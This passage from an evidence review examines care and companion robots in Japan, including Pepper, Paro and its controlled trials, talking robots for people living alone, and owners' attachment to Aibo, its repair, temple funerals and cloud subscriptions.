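Pepper's main job was to lead recreation using an exercise program called Ritsuko-style Rexercise, which a software company had built around a leisure expert's routines. A care worker picked a routine, and Pepper performed it, moving its arms and calling out instructions. Emotion recognition was of almost no use in these sessions, because the exercises came in the same order however residents reacted. Wright's magazine article describes care workers standing next to Pepper, copying its movements and repeating its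 instructions so that residents would join in. Pepper had few songs and routines, boredom set in after a few weeks, and staff used the robot less and less.

SoftBank built about 27,000 Pepper robots before halting production, which Reuters reported in June 2021. Some are still in use. A Taipei Times column on elder-care robots (2026) describes a Pepper slumped in the corner of a care home until someone rebooted it for an exercise class. A human handler stood beside it and did the same exercises.

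### More staff, less skilled work

Sakura's manager decided not to adopt any of the three robots because none had saved enough staff time. The home did accept other technology. Staff already kept records on iPads, and the home later adopted robotic vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted. Wright interviewed managers and staff at other Japanese homes that had bought care robots and found substantial evidence that these homes had largely stopped using them within a few months.

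Wright argues more broadly that the robots changed the work. Staff had to charge, clean, store, update and move each machine, which left less time for talking to residents and noticing how they were. He calls this deskilling, because simple manual tasks displace the part of the job that takes judgement and experience. The change also increased the distance between staff and residents, although care workers often describe good care as being close to someone.

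Gabriele Vogt, a scholar of Japan, accepts this argument and takes it further. In a review excerpted in the Japan-Zentrum's *New publication on robots in eldercare* (2025), she predicts that care workers would oppose even robots that were cheaper and fitted better into the working day, because they fear for the core of their profession, not for their jobs. Her prediction may be too strong, since Wright's evidence comes from short trials in one home and people are often slow at first with any new tool.

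In *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan*, Vogt and König (2021) describe how staff at Benesse, a large care company, were sceptical of electronic records until colleagues from each home had learned the system and taught it to the others. They visited four care homes around Tokyo, Osaka, Kyoto and Nara in early 2019, usually for half a day each, and interviewed managers. They found that staff were reluctant to use robots and often had to make extra adjustments when they did, while software for records and communication saved more time. Their visits were much shorter than Wright's stay, and they heard mostly from management. But managers who have paid for a robot have some reason to praise it, which makes the managers' lukewarm reports more convincing.

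Large surveys give more favourable results. In the Helpman Japan survey, 52.3% of care workers whose workplace had robots or information technology were satisfied with their jobs, compared with 45.6% of those without. Vogt and König suggest that the technology raised satisfaction, but better employers may simply buy more of it. Eggleston and colleagues dealt with this problem more carefully and still found a benefit, a 28% increase in care workers.

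The choice of machines explains much of the disagreement. The survey result mostly reflects sensors and lifting devices, whereas Paro and Pepper are useful only while someone is using them, usually with help. Wright also studied a lifting robot, but the staff rejected it after six weeks, and a survey wouldn't count that home as an adopter.

Eggleston and colleagues counted employees and asked whether homes had trouble keeping them, while Wright looked at what employees did at work. A home could hire more people, lose fewer of them and still give each one a duller job. If robots create work, homes that use them should have more staff, though tending the machines is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

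Two further survey results fit Wright's account of deskilling, though neither proves it. All of the growth in staff was among non-regular employees, and *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (World Economic Forum, 2021) reports that robot adoption also modestly reduced nurses' monthly wages. You would expect lower pay and less secure contracts if the work now required less skill, but also if robots let a home divide the work into shorter shifts, or if nurses did less paid overtime. Neither of those last two changes would necessarily make the job worse. Staff numbers and wages can't show which explanation is right. That would take observation like Wright's in homes that adopted sensors and kept them.

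Wright's suggestion about migrant workers has weaker support. Japanese staff told him that foreign carers don't know the traditional songs that matter so much in care homes. Since a robot could lead the singing instead, he expected robots to make it easier for migrants to work in care homes, but also to make the work less skilled and less secure. Homes with robots are more likely to employ foreign workers, but according to the World Economic Forum article, the link is not causal. At Benesse, it was electronic records that helped foreign workers, since typing Japanese is much easier for them than writing it by hand.

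Marshall, who otherwise admires the book, thinks Wright should have paid more attention to the politics and the money. By 2018 the national government had spent more than $300 million on a field whose world market was worth $48 million, of which Japan's share was $19 million. Demand from care homes does not easily explain that much spending. The hope of future exports was probably part of the reason, which would help explain why engineers built robots without consulting the people who would use them.

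### The care worker beside the robot

In all these accounts, the social robots work best when a member of staff is with them. Toshie Takahashi, who studies people's use of media, recorded an example at a Tokyo care home. Some residents were watching television and others were doing nothing when a nurse brought in Aibo and Paro. According to Takahashi, they became excited, smiled, and touched and talked to the robots. The excitement gradually wore off and a few people dozed. Then the nurse sat with them, and they chatted happily with her while holding Paro.

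It is hard to say how much of the pleasure in that scene came from Paro. The robot gave the residents and the nurse something to hold and talk about, but the residents may have welcomed a nurse sitting down to chat even without it. Marshall concludes from Wright's book that robots have little value for residents unless staff take part.

Staff-mediated use of a robot seal is a lot of work for the care worker, because the robot can't manage the session itself. The worker has to fetch a charged robot, introduce it to someone who may have forgotten it since the day before, keep the conversation going, notice if the resident becomes upset or starts pulling at the fur, and take the robot away without causing a scene.

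Even if all 37 of Sakura's care staff had worked a 40-hour week, an average of fewer than nine would have been on duty at any moment for 80 residents, with more in the day and fewer at night. A care worker who spends half an hour with one resident and Paro can't help anyone else during that time. Pepper takes less staff time per resident, since one worker can help it entertain a whole room, but that worker could also lead the exercises alone. The staff time is easier to justify if the home thinks of the robot as an activity, like a visit from a musician, than if it bought the robot to save labour.

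Designers have not always planned for this third person. Tamaki-Welply (2026) observed a LOVOT in a Japanese care facility for 48 hours over eight weeks and two other robots in France, and interviewed developers of such robots. One assumption she found built into the robots was that the user would be alone. This is often wrong in a care home, where residents depend on staff for much of what they do, including getting to the robot.

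Care workers also have a say in whether residents encounter a robot. Researchers at Benesse told Vogt and König that they often struggled to get consent from staff, residents and relatives before trying a new device in the company's own homes. The need for consent meant that several people who knew the resident could refuse.

Staff provided this supervision partly out of concern for residents and partly because of the robots' limitations. Sakura's staff watched people with Paro because they were worried about them, but they stood next to Pepper because the session didn't work otherwise. Care workers elsewhere were asking SoftBank for a Pepper that could manage without them. If the company had delivered one, many would no doubt have left it to run the class and gone to do something more urgent. Where staff supervise because a robot is inadequate, a better robot may therefore remove that safeguard.

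Staff supervision could lapse even with Paro. Once Ito had taken the seal to her room, no care worker chose when she used it, watched what happened or decided when she should stop, and some of the staff's deepest unease was about those hours.

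## Whether Paro and similar robots help older people

Residents of a Tokyo care home chatted happily over Paro, but a nurse was sitting with them, so it was unclear how much of their pleasure came from the robot. Controlled trials can separate the robot's effect from the nurse's. The most informative trial found that people with dementia looked at Paro and talked to it more than they did with an identical seal that was switched off, but they were not clearly happier or calmer. There is less evidence on other robots and on people living at home.

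### How Paro responds to handling

Paro is 57 centimetres long and weighs about as much as a newborn baby, so it fits on a lap. It cannot crawl, but it reacts to touch, sound and light. Stroking rewards whatever Paro has just done, so its behaviour gradually shifts towards what its user likes. It also learns the name people give it (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*). The user has nothing to learn, which matters for someone who can no longer follow instructions.

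Takanori Shibata based Paro's design on animal-assisted therapy, in which patients spend time with a live animal. He chose a baby harp seal because few people have handled one, so they are less likely to notice unrealistic behaviour than dog owners would be with a robot dog. The US Food and Drug Administration recognises Paro as a medical device, in a class for biofeedback equipment. This classification doesn't establish whether Paro relieves any symptom of dementia, which has to be tested in trials.

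Kazuyoshi Wada and Shibata did much of the early research, taking Paro into Japanese day centres and care homes in the 2000s. They asked older people about their mood, tested urine for signs of stress and watched how residents behaved around the robot. They reported better moods, less stress and more conversation. But the groups were small, the studies mostly compared people before and after they met Paro, and Shibata had invented the robot. People may also cheer up because something new is happening and visitors are taking an interest in them.

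Shibata later acknowledged some of these problems. In *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia*, Takayanagi, Kirita and Shibata (2014) list the risk of observer bias among the reasons evidence for Paro was still lacking. Their study used a better comparison, a stuffed lion. According to the review *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics*, the 30 participants talked more to Paro than to the lion and showed more positive emotion with it. Both objects led to more interaction with staff, so some of the social benefit seems to come from having any soft animal to talk about.

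### The trial with a switched-off Paro

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, tested Paro far more rigorously, in a trial of 415 people with dementia at 28 care homes in and around Brisbane, Australia. They randomly assigned whole homes so that residents in one group would not come across another group's seal. Nine homes received Paro, ten received Paro with its robotic features disabled, and nine continued their usual care.

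A research assistant handed each resident the seal with the same short script, left, and came back 15 minutes later to collect it. Residents were scheduled for three sessions a week for ten weeks. The researchers filmed everyone at intervals and timed how long they looked at the seal, spoke to it, or showed pleasure, anger or agitation. Care staff also rated each resident's agitation over the previous two weeks.

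The table gives the results over the ten weeks as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen person from the better group has about a 56% chance of doing better than a randomly chosen person from the other. If the groups did not differ, the chance would be 50%.

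| Outcome | Paro compared with switched-off Paro | Paro compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | No seal to look at |
| Talking to the seal | 0.29 more | No seal to talk to |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | 0.20 more |
| Neutral expression | No clear difference | 0.18 less |
| Agitation on video | No clear difference | 0.12 less |
| Agitation rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference |

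The middle column is the most important because it helps isolate the effect of Paro's movements, sounds and responses. Residents in the usual-care homes got no visit, greeting or soft object to hold, and any of these differences might explain why the Paro group did slightly better. The switched-off seal had the same fur and weight as Paro and came with the same visit and greeting. Compared with the switched-off seal, Paro had a clear effect only on attention.

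The estimate for pleasure favoured the working Paro over the switched-off seal, and the data are still compatible with a modest advantage, so "no clear difference" does not prove that the two were equally good. The advantage was clear in the first week (d = 0.59) but no longer statistically significant by week five. Residents still looked at the working Paro more than the silent one in week ten (d = 0.68), so its clear advantage lasted longer for attention than for pleasure. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the researchers found little sign of lasting benefit.

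Anger also rose slightly in weeks one and five among people who had Paro. The videos showed that a small group accounted for most of it. Some disliked being interrupted, some disliked other residents handling Paro, and some were upset when it was taken away, but they were not angry with the seal itself. Their reaction to its removal suggests that 15 minutes can be long enough for someone to mind losing the robot. Moyle and colleagues consider the increase in anger a possible adverse effect.

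The staff ratings are the weakest part of the trial, because many care workers left the form incomplete or blank. The researchers filled the gaps with earlier answers, which could have hidden a real change. Some of the positive findings, on the other hand, could be due to chance. Six of the 25 comparisons on the main outcomes were significant, and chance alone would produce about one at the usual 5% threshold. The result for visual attention is too strong to be a fluke, but I would put much less weight on the effect on agitation (d = 0.12).

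Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may work well where money is short. This is reasonable, but the "toy" in their study was a real Paro, heavy and well made, and an ordinary stuffed animal may do less. They also suggest using Paro when staff are busy elsewhere. Their evidence supports this for short sessions after which someone collects the robot, but not for a resident like Ito, who had Paro in her room for much longer.

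### A Japanese trial in group homes

According to Inoue and colleagues, theirs was the first randomised trial of Paro in Japan. It took place in six group homes in Tokyo and Hyogo, where small groups of people with dementia live together. Staff put Paro on a table in the day room, announced that it was there, and then tried to intervene only to stop anyone monopolising it. Some homes did this for an hour once a week and others three times a week, for a month. Every home had Paro, because the researchers thought earlier studies had shown that it worked.

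The main measure was a questionnaire in which care workers rate the severity of twelve symptoms, such as agitation, apathy and delusions, and how burdensome they find each one. Severity fell by about two points more with three sessions than with one, but the 95% range ran from 4.1 points more to 0.15 points less, so the difference could be due to chance. Burden fell by 3.3 points more with three sessions, a statistically significant difference.

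The burden result is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. Covid-19 ended the trial early, and the analysis included 85 people instead of the planned 147. Only six homes took part, so a new manager or one resident's crisis could shift a group's average. The groups also started with different average burden scores, 9.5 in the once-weekly homes and 5.8 in the others. The care workers who filled in the questionnaire knew how often Paro had been brought in. Shibata is a co-author, though he took no part in choosing homes or collecting and analysing data.

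Even if the finding is right, it doesn't contradict Wright's account of robots creating work. The questionnaire measures how hard a resident's symptoms are to cope with, not how much work it takes to fetch, charge and clean a robot. A care worker could easily find the symptoms less hard to cope with but have more work to do.

### What the reviews conclude

Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, combined the results of randomised trials published between 2015 and 2024. They found 34 reports with 2,476 participants and rated none of the reports as having a low risk of bias. They measured effects using Hedges' g, which is similar to Cohen's d, with positive values favouring the robot.

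Agitation improved by 0.32 across four Paro studies, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.71. Depression improved by 0.20 and quality of life by 0.15, but those intervals also included zero. Only the improvement in a broad category of neuropsychiatric symptoms, 0.44, was statistically significant, and in five cases out of six, removing a single study made it non-significant. The reviewers estimated that the true effect on agitation in a new setting would probably lie between −0.26 and 0.89, so a care home buying Paro could see a large improvement, none, or a slight worsening. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low for neuropsychiatric symptoms and very low for everything else, and conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use.

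This review also has problems, though none of them strengthens the evidence for robots. It covers children as well as older people, and its figure for depression includes data from scales designed for children. Three of the four trials in the agitation result also contribute the same kind of data to the neuropsychiatric result, so the two results are not independent. One passage attributes a figure from Moyle and colleagues to a Hong Kong trial.

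Earlier reviews were often more favourable, partly because they compared robots with usual care. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* examined sixteen systematic reviews published from 2017 to 2025, and all of them made this comparison. The Brisbane trial shows that a robot can do better than usual care without doing clearly better than a motionless seal.

The most positive result on medication comes from a 2023 meta-analysis of 12 Paro trials with 1,461 participants. *Development of Mind–Body Interventions for the Emergency Department* reports that the meta-analysis found a moderate reduction in drug use and small effects on anxiety, agitation and depression. Taking fewer sedatives would benefit people with dementia, who often receive them despite the side effects. But drug use depends on what doctors prescribe as well as on how patients feel, and doctors may be more willing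 to cut a dose when they know that a resident is receiving another treatment. Kim and Jeon did not pool results on medication, so their review doesn't settle whether Paro reduces drug use.

They did not pool the results on loneliness either. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, identify three earlier randomised trials in care facilities. Loneliness fell with Aibo and with Paro, but not with Pepper. The Pepper trial did find a large gain in emotional wellbeing, according to Kim and Jeon.

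The Aibo result dates from 2008, so it concerns the model Sony had already discontinued. In another early study, listed in *Pet-Assisted Therapy for Delirium and Agitation in Hospitalized Patients with Neurocognitive Impairment*, 18 people with dementia had one visit of about three minutes a week for three weeks, with Aibo, a live dog or no object. Studies like these can show whether someone reacts to a robot dog, but they provide very little evidence about living with one.

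### Robots for people who live alone

Murayama and Takase ran a trial in and around Tokyo with people aged 65 or over who lived alone and reported feeling lonely. They randomly assigned 36 people to receive BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, for four weeks, while 37 others received nothing until the study ended. The participants' average age was 82, nearly all were women, and none had been certified as needing long-term care.

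Loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group, on a scale from 20 to 80, and wellbeing rose by 1.9 points more, on a scale from 0 to 25. Depression and the number of contacts participants had with friends and family did not clearly change, so the robot neither led them to socialise more nor replaced other company, at least within a month. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that a 7-point difference in loneliness would be meaningful, because an earlier Paro trial had found one that large. They found less than half that difference, and even the top of its 95% range, 5.9, was below 7.

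People wrote most of BOCCO emo's conversation. When a participant spoke to the robot, a trained remote operator wrote a sympathetic reply, which the robot read out. Operators worked in shifts around the clock, and participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day. Relatives could also send messages, and the robot delivered greetings, quizzes and reminders automatically. Murayama and Takase expect their finding to apply to fully automated robots, since users of those describe similar experiences. I don't find this persuasive, because their participants thought the human replies made the conversation feel authentic. The trial is better evidence that kind messages from a stranger help than that a robot helps. A third group receiving the same messages by telephone would have shown what the robot added.

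Tests of fully automated robots have mostly been smaller or less rigorous. Five Japanese women aged 85 to 90, with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, kept a talking robot called RoBoHoN at home for 18 months. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* found no consistent improvement on psychological scales, but four of the five wanted to continue. That isn't a clinical result, but it is a good reason for them to have the robot. Nagata and Satake (2025) found that people with cognitive impairment who lived alone accepted a conversational robot well over 16 weeks, but described the benefits as preliminary.

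Evidence on LOVOT is weaker still. In a pilot with 15 single older adults, loneliness, happiness and quality of life improved after repeated sessions, but the pilot had no control group, as the review *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* notes. *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults*, a separate interview study, also describes benefits from LOVOT's company, but its small sample was all women.

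In *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks*, Baisch and Kolling (2026) found that longer use of the robotic pet went with lower acceptance of it, especially among lonely participants. One explanation they offer is that talking to a machine makes people more aware of being lonely.

### What happened when the robot was taken away

Researchers usually take the robot back when a trial ends, and few follow up on how participants manage without it. Yamazaki and colleagues (2023) did follow up, in *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults*. They lent RoBoHoN, a robot less than 20 centimetres tall, to 13 people near Osaka for one to four months. The participants were 83 years old on average and had some cognitive decline. All lived alone, although one had a private room in a nursing home. The robot sat in its station, said good morning and good night, sang, and talked about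 the news or the weather. The researchers questioned participants when they removed the robot and again two months later.

Twelve of the 13 said they had felt lonely afterwards. For nine, the loneliness lasted between a day and a week. They got used to the robot's absence, or housework, health problems and day care distracted them. The loneliness lasted a month for one woman and between one and two months for another, who still thought of the robot about seven times a day. A neighbour lent her a talking thermometer shaped like an animal as a substitute. None of the 13 regretted having had RoBoHoN.

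The woman in the nursing home fared worst. She had often screamed before the robot arrived, and staff noticed only after it was gone that talking to it had calmed her. She then screamed more often, especially at night, and was still lonely after two months. While she had the robot, however, she had grown more aggressive towards certain residents, apparently feeling that it was on her side. Her caregiver thought she should not be given the robot again, fearing that a second separation would make things worse.

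The questionnaires are harder to interpret. Average loneliness rose from 1.8 to 2.8 on a five-point scale in the two months after removal, even though most participants said they had recovered within a week. The researchers report no loneliness score from before the robot arrived, and they had no comparison group. The increase could mean that losing RoBoHoN left people worse off than if they had never had it, or equally that they returned to their normal level of loneliness once the robot stopped helping. A questionnaire before delivery would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

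The sample probably also understates attachment. Three other participants bought their own RoBoHoN when the researchers came to take theirs away, and the study excluded them because they had no period without one. They may well have been among those who would have missed it most.

People who miss a robot may also miss the contact with others that it gave them. In a Canadian study described in *Living with a robot at home*, one resident said of the robot, "I have a friend and he left", and added that he had liked seeing people through it. Another resident who had used the robot for video calls expected to manage perfectly well with the telephone by his bed.

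Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, would not call any of this attachment without further tests. In developmental psychology, attachment requires a person to turn to a particular figure for safety when frightened or unwell, and to explore more confidently because that figure is there. Khan and Blagrove argue that robot researchers often apply the term to liking, trust or frequent use. Yamazaki and colleagues did not demonstrate attachment by the developmental standard, since their questionnaire adapted items about human relationships, such as worrying about being abandoned. The distress was still real, and care homes and families have to plan for it.

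### How much benefit there is to weigh

The proven benefit is modest. Paro reliably holds the attention of people with dementia and gives some of them pleasure, especially in the first weeks. Its effects on agitation, depression and medication remain uncertain, and the best Japanese result on loneliness depended on human operators. Care homes can reasonably offer Paro to residents who enjoy it, just as they invite singers without requiring a clinical trial. But the evidence does not justify presenting the robot as a treatment or accepting a serious risk to a resident in order to use it.

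Nobody knows how common serious harm is. One severe reaction among 13 people is consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 36%. The evidence on benefit and on loss also comes from different situations. Moyle and colleagues studied 15-minute sessions, after which the robot was taken away, while RoBoHoN stayed in people's homes day and night. Short sessions limit how much a person comes to rely on the robot, and probably also how much comfort it can give.

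In the Brisbane trial, the gains had largely disappeared five weeks after the last session. If that is typical, a robot helps only while the person keeps using it, and months of regular use also make it hard to give up. A lender who plans to collect the robot after a month should decide before delivery what to do if the user cannot bear to part with it.

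## How owners became attached to Aibo, and what happened when support ended

People who buy a companion robot, unlike those who borrow one for a trial, expect to keep it. How long it works depends largely on the manufacturer. When Sony stopped repairing the first Aibo in 2014, owners turned to a small repair company and a Buddhist priest. Much of what people in Japan now do when a robot breaks, changes hands or can no longer be repaired began then. These customs suit robots that a good mechanic can fix, but are less useful for those that depend on the manufacturer's servers.

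### Design features that invite attachment

Sony's engineers wanted Aibo to have *seimeikan*, a "sense of life". *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno, 2021) describes how they rewrote two of the novelist Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to achieve this. Under the new rules, Aibo still could never harm a person, but it also had to love its owner. It had to put up with the owner's sloppy talk, though it could sometimes say nasty things back. The engineers thought a robot had to surprise people to seem alive.

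Aibo's designers also made it grow up. The first Aibo passed through four stages, from infancy to adulthood. According to Sony's online manual, *ヘルプガイド(Web取扱説明書)* (2018), the 2018 model takes about three years to mature, at a pace that depends on how its owner treats it. Its repertoire widens, the words it responds to change, and its personality may become clingy or wild. The manual describes new behaviour as a sign of growth and advises owners to praise the robot when it does something new. This gives owners some of the credit for what the robot does next. It also makes the robot hard to replace, since a new one would need another three years to mature.

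Aibo needs very little care, because it walks to its own charger, but it behaves as if it needs a lot. Its software tracks the strength of several "desires", including affection, curiosity and sleep. When the desire for affection is high, the robot comes over to its owner, or whimpers if nobody plays with it. It treats a stroke on the head as praise and a tap on the back as a scolding. Miyazawa and Yoshie (2026), in *Emotional Engagement and Well-Being in Japanese Households Through Aibo*, found that owners felt the robot needed them and responded to their care. They interviewed only five people, recruited through online owner groups and personal contacts, so these owners were probably unusually devoted.

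The 2018 model learns faces without anyone registering them, and learns them faster the more often it sees them. It behaves differently towards people it "likes". It can also mistake one person for another. Kamino, Šabanović and Jung interviewed 13 robot owners in 2023 for *The Lifecycle of Social Robots*, including a man who had inherited his mother's Aibo. She had been terminally ill in a hospital that allowed no human visitors, and the robot was with her when she died. Her son looked so much like her that Aibo took him for her and kept coming up to him every day. He felt it was searching for his mother. He and his wife found this so hard to watch that they reset the robot, which permanently erased what it had learned.

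Unpredictability may be the easiest of these features to produce, since a fault can cause it. In *Robot Companions*, Gygi retells two incidents from the anthropologist Akinori Kubo's fieldwork among owners of the first Aibo. At one meeting, an Aibo walked up to a paper screen, looked around and put its head through it. The owner put this down to a reckless personality, though an engineer would say that the sensors had failed to register the paper as an obstacle. Aibo also tended to ignore people who asked for its paw if its speech recognition handled their voices badly, and this looked like dislike. Gygi argues that the robot seemed most like a person when it failed to do as it was told, though this presumably holds only while the failures are harmless and someone is there to laugh at them.

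Owners did much to build this attachment themselves. Some of Sony's developers had expected the robot's metallic look to appeal to affluent men who liked technology. Women in their fifties and older also bought it, and owners made clothes for it and wrote cute dancing programs. In *Technology as Mediation*, Kubo (2010) concluded that owners came to be attracted by something profoundly different from what the engineers had supposed. A company can therefore invite attachment but has limited control over the form it takes.

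Each LOVOT has its own voice, but the robot relies more on touch. Its warm body and raised arms invite people to pick it up, and it then draws in its wheels so its owner can carry it like a toddler. Holding a warm robot leaves less to interpret than watching a plastic dog pause in front of a screen. Other manufacturers have taken up the idea. Casio's small pet robot Moflin apparently becomes more expressive the more its owner pets or hugs it, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026).

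None of these features requires the robot to speak, and none requires the owner to be lonely or confused.

### Repairs after Sony stopped

The 3,000 Aibos that Sony set aside for Japan in 1999 sold out in 20 minutes, according to *Remembering AIBO*. By January 2006, the company had sold more than 150,000 worldwide. It then announced that it would end production by March as part of a restructuring that also shrank its robotics unit, according to *Sony to stop producing AIBO, the robot dog* (2006). Sony's "AIBO Clinic" continued to repair the robots until 2014.

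Owners had at first assumed that Aibo could not die, because a machine's parts can be replaced. Emiko Norimatsu, who helps run the repair company A-FUN, told Kamino and colleagues that Sony's announcement ended this belief. An Aibo that nobody could repair was as good as dead. So the idea of robot death that later fascinated foreign journalists has at least as much to do with the supply of spare parts as with religion.

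Deccan Chronicle's *Japanese now have funerals for robotic pet dogs* describes a woman whose Aibo stopped moving in May 2014. She emailed a former Sony employee in the robot's voice, asking whether it had to die now that it couldn't walk. She had never thought its life had a limit. Many other owners had already thrown away Aibos that needed repair, before there was anyone besides Sony to ask for help.

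Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony engineer, founded A-FUN in 2011, and the company began repairing old Aibos in 2014. Staff first warn the customer that the repair may cost as much as $700, will take at least two weeks and may not succeed. They ask who plays with the robot, how often and on what kind of floor, since these affect how the robot wears. Then they have to find parts that are no longer made.

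The first parts came from a few owners who gave up one of their own Aibos so that A-FUN could fix others. Later, people began to offer robots that had belonged to their dead parents, because they felt guilty about putting them out with the rubbish. Refurbishing one robot takes five or six donated ones. A-FUN calls donating a robot *kentai*, a word normally used for leaving one's body to medical science. The company chose it so that owners would not feel they were discarding anything.

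A-FUN is careful with scratches because owners see them as a record of their life with the robot. Some have said that without them it would be a different Aibo. Khan and Blagrove list the psychologist Mary Ainsworth's criteria for a close emotional bond, one of which is that no other individual can replace the one it is formed with. An owner who wants the same Aibo back, scratches included, seems to meet that criterion. The owners' remarks don't show whether they would turn to an Aibo when frightened, as the stricter developmental definition of attachment requires, but many of them were clearly attached in the looser sense.

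Owners in Miyazawa and Yoshie's study felt a sense of loss even when their robots were only away for repair, which they compared to a stay in hospital. Sony, Sharp and Groove X encourage the comparison, a practice that is both kind and good marketing. The companies send owners updates on the "diagnosis", and Sony's app shows an Aibo under repair with an ice pack on its head. One owner of Sharp's RoBoHoN was happy that the staff treated hers as a living thing.

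### The temple services in Chiba

A-FUN arranges funerals for donated Aibos before taking them apart. Norimatsu had heard an unconventional priest, Bungen Ōi, on local radio and asked him for help. Since 2015, Ōi has held the services at Kofukuji, a centuries-old temple in Isumi, Chiba Prefecture. ISPR's *Japanese owners hold funerals for ‘dead’ robot dogs* (2015) shows the robots lined up on the altar there. Each robot wears a tag with its family's name and where it lived, and staff prop up its head so that it faces forward.

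White attended the sixth service, in April 2018, with about fifty other people and 109 robots. Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra, a central Buddhist text, and released the robots' spirits from their bodies. He then recited a prayer he had written, which mentions dynamite, radium and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. A small humanoid robot called Palro recited the closing sutra. Afterwards A-FUN's employees, who outnumbered the owners, packed the Aibos and sent them to the service centre for parts.

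A-FUN benefits from these services because it needs donors, and a respectful farewell makes it easier for owners to give up their robots. Norimatsu and Ōi both firmly deny that money is the motive, and they may well be sincere. Emiko Norimatsu says the main purpose is closure for the owners, who usually tell the company afterwards that they are glad their robot could be useful.

Robot funerals are less common than press photographs can make them seem. According to Kamino and colleagues, A-FUN arranges them for sixty or seventy Aibos a year, though more owners would like one. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of the robots Sony had sold by 2006. White and Katsuno call the scene "admittedly marginal". The services show what some devoted owners and their repairers wanted, but not how most people parted with an Aibo, which was probably by leaving it in a cupboard.

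### Did owners believe the robots were alive?

Owners mostly did not believe that their Aibos were literally alive. Kubo found that they did not attribute *inochi*, the ordinary Japanese word for life, to the robots, but saw them as an "enigmatic existence" that they could not quite place. Gygi uses this finding to argue against the popular explanation that Japanese people traditionally see objects as animate.

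White and Katsuno describe a playful attitude among the people they met, who knew that Aibo was a manufactured object but enjoyed treating it as alive and felt no need to decide whether it really was. In his prayer, Ōi says that inanimate and animate things do not differ, yet his phrase for the spirit in the machine leaves open whether there is one. Matsunaga, a technology consultant, told White and Katsuno more frankly that he thinks his possessions have spirits because he wants to think so.

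Elena Knox and Katsumi Watanabe also studied the rites, in a 2018 conference paper that White and Katsuno draw on. They found that A-FUN's staff speak of "surgery" instead of repair. The word reflects how A-FUN thinks customers want staff to treat a robot, but it is not evidence of a belief that the robot is alive. Knox and Watanabe also noted that Sony's engineers and advertisements did not at first identify Aibo as a dog. Owners and journalists assumed the likeness, and Sony later embraced it.

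The studies by White and Katsuno and by Kubo could both have missed owners who privately believed that their Aibo loved them. White and Katsuno quote the priest, the repairer and other enthusiasts at length but hardly any ordinary owners, and people who run a ceremony may have a subtler view of it than those who attend. Kubo spent time with owners, but they were hobbyists who met to swap Aibo clothes and software they had written.

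In interviews by Kamino and colleagues, the wife of the man who had reset his mother's Aibo said she often worried about what would happen to the robot when she died, as the couple had no children to take it. Then she laughed and added that she turned it on and off whenever it suited her. She evidently did not think the robot was alive, but she worried about it anyway. Reminding her that Aibo is a machine would tell her nothing new and would probably not make parting any easier. Her case differs from that of residents with dementia who take Paro for a real seal.

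### The 2018 Aibo and its cloud plan

Norimatsu believes the temple services helped persuade Sony to bring Aibo back. White and Katsuno accept this, but their support for it comes from Norimatsu, who has a motive for believing it. Fortune's *Sony Is Bringing Back Its Robot Dog a Decade After Retiring It* (2017) gives a more commercial reason, that Sony wanted to restore its reputation for innovation after years of restructuring. The new model sold 20,000 units in its first six months, according to CP24's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy ‘aibo’* (2026).

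The important change in the 2018 Aibo was its connection to Sony's servers. The robot needs a subscription called the Basic Plan to grow. It sends what it has learned to the cloud, where Sony keeps a regular backup, and receives new functions and security updates. Izumi Kawanishi, the head of Sony's robotics business, suggested in a 2018 interview that the robot's "essence" is stored on the servers.

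Backing up a robot's memories has advantages. After an earthquake struck the Noto peninsula on 1 January 2024, LOVOT owners asked Groove X's founder, Kaname Hayashi, what they should do in a disaster. He told them that a LOVOT's memories were safe if it was online, and that they should not feel guilty about leaving it behind. This advice could save the life of an owner who might otherwise go back into a damaged house. Groove X and Sharp also offer to move a robot's memories into a new body once the old one is beyond repair, and Groove X's representative even called LOVOT's life "eternal".

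Not every owner finds it comforting to have an Aibo's memories moved to a new body. One told Kamino and colleagues that she would not know what to make of a new body with all the old memories, and wondered whether it was right to duplicate a life in that way. The transfer preserves an individual Aibo only if its identity lies in its data, but the owners who wanted their Aibo's scratches left alone identified it with its body.

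Under the two views, different people also control how long the robot lasts. A-FUN could keep a first-generation Aibo going without Sony's help if it could find parts such as leg motors, but donated parts can't replace the 2018 model's servers if Sony closes them. Kamino and colleagues cite the robot ethicist Kate Darling, who asks whether charging people to keep a robot "alive" is a fair use of the market or exploitation. The worry is reasonable because customers who are attached to their robot can't easily switch to a competitor. A company could raise the fee considerably before they gave up, and the most attached customers would pay the most.

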